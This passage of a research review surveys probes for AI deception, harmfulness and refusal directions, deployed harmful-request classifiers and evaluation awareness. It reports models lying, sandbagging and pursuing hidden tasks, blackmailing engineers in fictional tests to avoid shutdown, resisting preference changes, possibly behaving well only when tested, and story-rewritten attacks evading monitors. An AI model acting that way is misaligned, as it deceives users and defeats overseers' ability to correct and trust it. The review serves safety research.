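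EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, saw similar results in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. Nineteen teams tested detectors on models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. One of the organisers' probes had an AUROC of 0.950 on a Qwen model's lies in one dataset and 0.617 in another. After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a broader collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets and significantly worse than chance on at least one.

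EleutherAI's main detector used a small language model to fact-check the transcript. It averaged 0.926 in the contest without access to the suspect model's activations, and 0.945 when the team added signals from inside the model. But text-based detectors can succeed for reasons unrelated to deception. EleutherAI took 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B could answer, and attached the same reply to each, a claim not to know the answer. Three other models still detected the false denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They could do this because a question that one language model can answer is one that others can probably answer too.

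A more flexible detector does not solve the transfer problem either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie. On the types of lies in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. The detectors transferred better between types of lies that were similar on the surface. For example, training on one kind of lie about lacking an ability helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, while training on factual lies did not help detect lies in role-play.

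### When the examples may not be deception

These tests assume that the labels are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, defined as systematically trying to create a false belief to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, while a poker player bluffs because of how the opponent is likely to react. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be more like the opossum, responding to the name without trying to create a false belief.

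The same output can come from deception or from a learned reflex, so a single transcript isn't enough to tell them apart. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation and watching how the behaviour responds. For instance, a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may have learned only that whining works. If its owner stops believing the act and the dog keeps whining, reflex is the better explanation. Researchers could similarly vary what a model believes about its audience, but doing this properly for every example in a large dataset would be a lot of work.

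Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent has to tell the president whether documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but also described the agent's rigid posture and racing pulse. MASK counts this as dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

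The argument also suggests that a shared direction need not exist. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, yet contain no feature for that tactic, because it finds each move through a fresh search. Deception could likewise be a pattern in behaviour without a common internal cause. Smith and colleagues expect simpler forms of deception to rely on separate mechanisms. They accept that probes trained on simple lies might still detect strategic ones, but point out that nobody can check this without clear examples of strategic lies.

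Definitions of lying that ignore intention, like the one in *Telling FIBS*, make examples easier to collect but can count harmless statements as lies. EleutherAI cites a Liars' Bench example that few people would call lying, in which a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says it is in Luxembourg.

### Several kinds of deception, narrow data or wrong labels

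*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that deception is several things. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with many different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, some aimed at specific kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment. Across ten test datasets, the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single pair had 0.721. Choosing the best specific pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The paper therefore recommends matching probes to the kind of deception an organisation fears most. But the researchers chose those pairs using the test results, so some of the gain is luck. Probes trained on the same kinds of examples as the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so even well-chosen instructions leave most of the gap between the standard pair and these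 probes.

Different kinds of deception have partly overlapping representations. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. The two deception directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, against about 0.01 for random directions. Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), and probes trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous ones fairly well (0.918). The overlap was less useful for identifying the type of lie, as a probe trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

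A shared direction can exist even when probes trained on narrow data fail to find it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, factual-truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B failed on sycophancy, with AUROCs of only about 0.55, but a single linear probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one.

Even so, a probe can work on all its training datasets without the model having one concept of deception. Suppose two kinds of lies shift activations along d₁ and d₂, which are at right angles. A probe along d₁ + d₂ detects both, even though the model represents them separately. Testing the probe on a kind of lie missing from its training data is more informative, but the evidence from such tests conflicts. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining several types of lies in training did not improve detection of new types. But in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes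 on 28 sources, and these transferred well to AI agents carrying out hidden tasks. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

Part of that success may come from the format. Most of the training conversations end with a follow-up question about the model's honesty or conduct, and in the tests the researchers inserted a similar question after each of the agent's actions. The probe therefore read a "yes" or "no" in both cases, however different the preceding text was. Performance kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples. Every sample drew equally on all 28 sources, so this experiment doesn't show whether more variety would also help.

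Wrong labels are common. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck their examples, about 25% of the labels changed, and in one category 46% did. Systematic labeling errors could explain poor transfer. For example, if every answer given under an instruction to lie is labeled a lie, some labels will be wrong, and the data may be too narrow to expose the mistake. A probe can then learn to detect the instruction and fail where there isn't one. Random errors cannot explain poor transfer because they would also lower scores within a dataset, where scores are often close to perfect.

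Of the three explanations, narrow data has the most direct support, because Kumar restored detection on unseen styles by changing only the training examples. That result covers changes of style but not new kinds of lies. Luikham's cosine similarities suggest that different kinds of deception share some but not all of their structure. Better labels would help measure how much is shared, but no study has yet shown that better labels improve transfer.

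### Transfer in larger models

*Telling FIBS* provides the main evidence that transfer improves with size. Almost every type of probe detected hidden tasks better in larger Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 models, and all did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Nearly all the training conversations came from other models, so probes on larger models had no advantage from being trained on those models' own lies, which might have been clearer. Probes on larger models were also less sensitive to the wording of the follow-up question, which changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5 2B but by no more than 0.06 from 9B upwards.

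Each model produced its own test episodes, which is a weakness because more capable agents may pursue a hidden task in clearer steps. The smallest models may also have trouble relating the follow-up question to what they just did.

Studies with narrower training data show little or no improvement in larger models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both an 8B and a 70B Llama model, and 0.59 and 0.62 in the respective chat versions. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in probe performance on both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, so the larger model's probes depended just as heavily on how researchers had trained them. In the informal test, the role-playing probes scored 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157 on sandbagging for Llama models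 at 1B, 3B and 8B, even though detection within the role-playing dataset improved with size.

Larger models are better at recognising lies when asked directly. With no lie-detection training, Qwen3 235B had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on the examples Hopkins and colleagues collected, while small models were close to chance. But most models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. They may therefore be judging the transcript as an outside reader would, without drawing on a memory of having lied.

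## Harmful intent, refusal and preferences

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tested probes for harmful intent in their large deployed models. The intent is nearly always the user's. A probe described this way might detect that a request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse it, or that the model itself aims to cause harm, and any of these can be true without the others.

| Case | Harmful request | Refusal | Model aims to cause harm |
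|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines to help with a cyberattack | yes | yes | no |
| A disguised request tricks the model into helping | yes | no | no |
| The model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen program | no | yes | no |
| The model secretly sabotages a user's code while fixing a bug | no | no | yes |

Many training sets contrast the first case, harmful requests that the model refuses, with ordinary questions that it answers. A probe can separate the two groups by detecting either the harmful request or the refusal, and these training sets provide no information about the last case.

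### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, measured at the tokens after the instruction. In every model, a single direction largely controlled refusal. Adding this direction made the models refuse even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

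Arditi and colleagues chose the direction from many candidates by its effect on refusal, so it does concern refusal. But the instructions they used to compute it also differed in harmfulness, so it could represent both properties. In the yoga example, the intervention may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal for which the model then produced a justification.

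One direction can be enough to control refusal without being the only one that does. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on the model's output instead of averaging activations. They looked for whole cones of directions, of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular and every direction r in the cone influences refusal. With N = 2, the cone is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested.

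Wollschläger and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to see whether the cone's number of dimensions grows with model size. At every size, some directions in the cone lost their effect as they added dimensions, but in smaller models this happened with fewer dimensions. They conclude that larger models "appear to support" cones of higher dimension, and suggest that the reason is the models' width, which rises from 1,536 to 5,120.

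Five perpendicular directions fit easily into 1,536 dimensions, so lack of room can't explain the result. But the search has more than three times as many numbers to adjust in the widest model, and it might succeed more often for that reason alone. Running the search inside a random subspace of the same size in every model would distinguish this effect from a real change in how refusal is represented. Until someone does that, the result is weak evidence that refusal becomes more complex with scale.

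Perpendicular directions can also be parts of one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues changed activations along one refusal direction, activations along a perpendicular direction also changed in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that don't affect each other anywhere in the network, and still found several. Each new direction had less effect than the ones before it. All the searches used the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

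Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as lacking an ability or enough information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differ, though those for safety and policy refusals are closer to one another than to the rest. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The kinds of refusal share a core set of sparse autoencoder features, and the features specific to one kind mostly affect the style of the reply, which may explain why the trade-offs are so similar.

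### Whether models represent harmfulness separately

Cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one can show whether an activation reflects harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. A few formatting tokens between these positions mark the end of the user's turn.

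At the end of the instruction and again at the end of the prompt, the team averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful average and the refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the accepted harmful requests were closer to the average for accepted requests, and the refused harmless requests were closer to the average for refused ones. So activations at the end of the instruction mainly reflect harmfulness, while those at the end of the prompt mainly reflect refusal.

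Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. Random directions at that model's width would typically have a cosine below 0.02, so the two are weakly related. The cosine would also be low for a single concept if the model encoded it differently at the two positions, which makes the causal evidence more important.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

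A reader of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is not refusing, because the model has answered the question. The authors replied that the refusal direction elicits words that express refusal in context, and may not represent the idea of declining to answer. This limits the test, because if the direction promotes the word "No", the answer stays "No" whether or not the model's judgement of the request has changed. The test is good evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement.

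The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals is useful for monitoring. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, reduced the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to flag unsafe content. The harmfulness signal also changed little after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026), a later fine-tuning method, is meant to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

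Models may represent different kinds of harm differently. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A detector trained only on requests about weapons could therefore miss requests about fraud. The study covers three model families but doesn't test whether harmfulness and refusal separate further as models grow.

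### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders under changed conditions

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to isolate single concepts, detect harmful intent more reliably than an ordinary linear probe. They used Gemma 2 9B and labelled each prompt by what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused, so their study measures recognition of harmful requests.

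The test data came from different sources than the training data and included new jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts with dangerous wording, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A probe that detected only dangerous wording would misclassify these prompts as harmful.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the original kind of data and 0.999 on the changed data. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the changed data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

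Part of the problem is that the autoencoders lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations, performance fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on the changed data, but by at most 0.003 on data of the original kind. They had expected the reverse, because a probe with only a few interpretable features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They suggest that the linear probe may capture a mixture of many concepts, and that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few in the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study, also found no consistent advantage for autoencoder features over simpler methods.

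The autoencoders did help to clean the data. One of their best features for separating the classes responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe beat the autoencoders, but its success was partly due to this cleaning.

### Harmful requests to deployed models

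Near-perfect scores on research datasets don't carry over to deployed systems, where false alarms must be very rare and attackers keep changing their prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), tested probes that detect requests about biological weapons on the largest of a group of Claude 3 Sonnet models. The best linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining only the model's last layer did slightly better than a classifier a quarter of the model's size.

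The retrained last layer handled new attacks better than its results on familiar data suggested. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the large model underneath, which would mean that representations in larger models generalise better, but they did not test this by fitting the same detector to smaller models. Nobody had designed attacks specifically against these detectors either.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because many legitimate security questions look almost the same. They trained the probes on shorter prompts and also tested them on prompts of around 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request appeared alongside large amounts of ordinary code.

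With prompts this long, the way a probe combines its scores for individual tokens matters a great deal. One linear probe takes the average over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w·hᵢ

Another uses the same weights but keeps a running average and takes its highest value:

mᵢ = ½(w·hᵢ) + ½mᵢ₋₁, score = max mᵢ

If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the overall average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, while the running average reaches nearly 5. But using the maximum running average also gives every harmless prompt 900,000 chances to produce a high score by accident.

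The table shows both problems. The attention probe is a small nonlinear network that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, averages the token scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The last two rows are language models that take the prompt text as input. The weighted error gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
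|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, overall average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe with windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The same linear direction misses almost every long attack with one rule and almost none with the other. The activations must therefore contain the signal, and the first probe misses the attacks because it dilutes that signal. Comparisons between models of different sizes could be misleading for the same reason if one model concentrates the signal in fewer tokens.

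In the paper's detailed results, the best probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than either language model in the table, although the text says it outperforms all the language models. The error bars are wide, and probes take far less compute to run. The best arrangement used the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts. Disguised attacks remained a weakness. The attention probe missed 42.5% of requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Google has since used Kramár and colleagues' findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

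Anthropic's later system scores the whole exchange, including the model's reply, as the reply is being written. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had to solve a problem with the labels. Two conversations may open identically before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. So they weighted the loss at token t by

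exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where z is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. With scores of −3, −3 and 3, the third token gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless without a penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs a lot.

The team fitted a single linear probe to all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of these attempts succeeded. Using fewer layers gave worse results. The probe almost matched a classifier the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The two made different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

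In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, a probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness. This is strong evidence that harmful exchanges are detectable in a large model. The label covers both the request and the reply, but a harmful reply does not imply that the model had a harmful aim, because it may have followed a request it should have refused.

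These experiments don't establish a trend with model size. Each experiment's main results come from a single model, and the topics, attacks and thresholds differ too much to compare a 9-billion-parameter Gemma with Gemini or Claude.

### Preferences and utility functions

What a model prefers is closer to its own aims than what it recognises in a request. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated each question with the options in reverse order, then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model prefers it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

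P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that were not used to fit it, the more coherent the preferences are.

Preferences became more coherent with scale. The paper mostly measures scale by scores on the MMLU knowledge test, so the trend concerns capability more than parameter count. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the most capable models produced one in fewer than 1%. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option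 more than 60% of the time.

Linear probes predicted an outcome's utility from the activations for its description, and were more accurate in larger models. Some of that improvement is expected, because if a small model's choices are inconsistent, the utilities fitted to them are noisy and no probe can predict them well. The probes' accuracy also approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the choices, which is a stronger finding. But the paper reports results from the best layer of each model, which favours models with more layers, and a probe might succeed by detecting how pleasant an outcome sounds.

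Mazeika and colleagues argue that these are value systems, not just biases repeated from the training data. They cite the open questions and a test in which models valued intermediate steps according to their likely results. This effect disappeared when the researchers made those results unrealistic.

The results should be read with caution because a coherent ranking could describe the character a model is playing, or what it expects people to prefer, and a more capable model would produce either more consistently. Part of the trend could also come from more capable models reading the questions better. A weak model that always picks option A will choose each outcome half the time when the options are shown in both orders, so it appears to have no preferences. The choices are also mostly statements about hypothetical outcomes, with no consequences for the model.

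The most striking results also depend on the formula. To compare human lives in different countries, the researchers fitted the utility of N lives in each country as

U(N) = a·ln N + b

"Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper models the utility of N lives in a given country as a ln N + b. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. A difference of 0.23 in b gives a rate of 1.3 when a = 1, but 10 when a = 0.1. An extreme rate can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that it hardly responds to the number of lives.

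Preferences also became more alike in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models' training data overlaps. If so, the convergence reflects the data as much as model size.

### The model's own aim to cause harm

None of the probes above measures whether a model itself aims to cause harm. The DeepMind and Anthropic probes were trained on users' requests or on exchanges in which users sought dangerous information, so they might give a high score when a model refuses a harmful request and a low one when it sabotages an ordinary task. Their success in large models is not evidence that those models' own harmful aims would be easy to detect.

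Some of the utility results are reassuring. More capable models were increasingly averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. They were also less willing to have their preferences changed. Mazeika and colleagues found this concerning, but noted that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. Both findings come from the models' stated choices.

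*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier behavioural tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 could influence blackmail, but an emotion that makes blackmail more likely is different from an aim to harm someone.

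To train a probe for a model's own intent to harm, researchers would need examples in which the request is harmless but the model does harm on purpose, and examples in which it does the same harm by mistake. A deliberate bug and an accidental one can be identical in the code, so telling them apart requires independent evidence of what the model was trying to do, which is as hard to obtain as evidence of what a lying model believes.

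## Signals that a model is being tested

Much of the evidence about models' aims comes from staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. If the model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave well only during the test, so the results would not show how it treats ordinary users. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness".

Asking a model whether it is being tested is a poor measure of its ability to detect tests, because the question itself suggests a test. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals. If the internal signal that a model is being tested became clearer in larger models, tests of those models would be less trustworthy, but evaluators could more easily check whether a model had detected the test.

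### A direction from 203 questions

The main studies of model size use a method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). The method uses 203 questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. Each question appears twice, once with each answer. Researchers average the activations at the answer letter across answers that imply testing, then do the same for answers that imply ordinary use (deployment). The concept direction is the difference between these two averages.

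Nguyen and colleagues then applied the direction to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half of the prompts come from evaluations and half from deployment. One deployment prompt, for example, requests a lecture on a project-planning method. They scored each prompt by averaging the dot products between the direction and the activations at the prompt's tokens. The labels record only where each prompt came from, so they don't show whether the model represents it as a test.

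In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80, while a random direction scored 0.517. Prompt length scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so neither cue alone explains the result. But the direction misclassified some real users' requests that looked like benchmark maths problems.

It also classified 100% of insider-trading scenarios, 94% of sandbagging scenarios and 81% of role-playing scenarios as tests. Researchers use the same kinds of scenarios to evaluate deception probes. In the insider-trading and sandbagging sets, deceptive transcripts tended to look more test-like than honest ones, so a deception probe trained on them might partly detect signs of a test.

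### Opposite results on model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that the signal grows as a power of model size. They studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and took the distance of each model's best AUROC from 0.5. A power law for this measure has the form

|AUROC − 0.5| ≈ c·Nᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and c and b are constants. The distance cannot exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must fail at some size, which limits its use for the forecasts that Chaudhary and colleagues propose.

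In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied the method to 11 other models and found no such law. The table gives each model's highest AUROC, the position of the layer that achieved it as a share of the model's depth, and the model's accuracy when asked directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation or deployment.

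| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
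| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 51.5% |

With 400 prompts, an AUROC near 0.75 has a sampling error of about 0.024. The fall in AUROC for Gemma 2 is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the two largest Qwen models could be. Gemma 2 27B does no better than prompt length on the same prompts.

### Different models and different measures

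The two studies' main results come from different models. Chaudhary and colleagues' trend covers Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1, while Manek tested Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Differences in training between generations could therefore produce opposite trends even if both sets of measurements are right. Chaudhary and colleagues report a total of 15 models but name only ten from their four families, so the total may include Qwen models that they left out of the trend.

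They excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous and other researchers had reported that Qwen's training data included some benchmarks. Their appendix shows that the signal in Qwen 2.5 did not grow with size, which agrees with Manek. Excluding Qwen partly for its unusual results makes the remaining trend look more general than it is.

Manek also found little sign that Qwen had memorised these prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, Qwen models reproduced the rest no better than the other families. The prompts were harder for all 11 models to predict than similar ones from the same dataset. These checks don't rule out that the models learned about AI evaluations more generally from their training text.

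Chaudhary and colleagues tested five sizes of Gemma 3, from 0.27 to 27 billion parameters, but only one or two sizes each of Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. Manek suggests that they missed irregular trends because they had only one or two sizes per family, which is not true of Gemma 3. Gemma 3 is thus their best evidence for a trend within a family, and they describe its 27B model as an outlier whose pattern across layers differs from the rest of the family's.

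The measures also differ. One study uses the AUROC's distance from 0.5, while Manek takes the highest AUROC. If one layer has an AUROC of 0.60 and another has 0.20, the first measure favors the layer at 0.20 (a distance of 0.30 against 0.10), while Manek's selects the layer at 0.60. A model whose best layer gives reversed scores would therefore look strong in one study and weak in the other. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found such reversals with a related method, with AUROCs below chance at several layers, especially in Olmo models.

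The direction's correct sign is unclear. Both studies describe the direction as the difference between testing and deployment activations, which would normally make test prompts score higher. But Manek calculates AUROC with deployment as the positive class, so a value above 0.5 means deployment prompts score higher. Manek warns against interpreting the sign, because the direction comes from answer letters and the scores come from whole prompts. For the same reason, a high AUROC shows that the direction separates the two kinds of prompts, but not that the model represents benchmark questions as tests of itself.

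Both studies also chose the best layer using the same prompts they used for the final score, which favours deeper models. Chaudhary and colleagues found a substantially higher peak in GPT-OSS 20B with its default chat format than with two alternatives, so a model's position on the size curve can also change with prompt format.

### Peaks in the first layers

In Manek's results, the best layer is near the end of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models and earlier in the largest ones, except that the smallest Qwen model peaks a third of the way through. Manek tentatively suggests that small models need most of their layers to make surface cues separable, while large models represent the test setting more abstractly and have that information available from the start.

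The position of the earliest peak makes this unlikely. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 2% is the first layer. Manek numbers layers from one and reads the activation that enters each layer. At the first layer, that activation is the token's starting vector, which contains nothing from the rest of the text.

The vector for the letter "A" is then the same after every question. If "A" implied testing as often as "B" did, the two averages would be identical and there would be no direction. But the 203 pairs cannot split evenly, so a small difference between the vectors for "A" and "B" remains, and the method rescales it to full length. Each token also gets the same score whatever words surround it, so such a direction can separate prompts by their vocabulary and punctuation but cannot represent the idea of being tested.

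If Manek's code numbers layers from zero, the model has run one layer by the peak, which still gives it little opportunity to interpret a whole prompt. The early peaks are probably not due to chance, since Chaudhary and colleagues found peaks at layer 2 in Qwen 2.5 32B and layer 3 in Gemma 3 27B. But the signal peaks later in Llama 3.3 70B, so not all large models have early peaks. The peak in Gemma 2 27B is poor evidence about depth, because the signal is weak even at its peak.

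The layer where a probe performs best also depends on which tokens it reads. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probes on the last token of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers of the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model but fell to roughly chance in later layers. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, probes could also separate the prompts in the middle layers. A probe can therefore perform best in early layers even though later layers still contain the information.

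### Tests that do not look like tests

Benchmark questions usually have a distinctive format, such as four lettered options, so a probe meant to detect testing may detect only the format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this in Llama 3.1 8B by having another model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark questions. A logistic probe trained to separate benchmarks from chat classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation, but none of the conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without a benchmark format, had almost no effect.

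Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of source and format. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and identified all the conversational test prompts. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the underlying concept, but it was evaluated on examples from the same four sources it was trained on. The conversational test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues, which give little indication of a test. The probe may have learned to recognise that dataset and the style of the model that rewrote the requests.

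These probes differ from the answer-letter direction in the size studies, so the 94.5% figure does not directly apply to those studies. But it shows that high accuracy on benchmark and chat prompts is weak evidence that a model has a concept of testing.

Matched prompts are a better starting point. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its directions from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as whether the model is told it is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, which have 7 to 49 billion parameters. The signal was present in Olmo models before any instruction training, and instruction training strengthened it. But the prompts used for scoring still came from benchmarks and real chats, which differ in topic, style and length.

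### Internal signals and behaviour

Manek's strongest signal, with an AUROC of 0.873, comes from Llama 3.2 1B. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 79% at the best threshold, while the model's own answers are near chance at 50.8%. The model may simply be bad at following the instructions, since it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts, so this gap need not mean that it is hiding anything.

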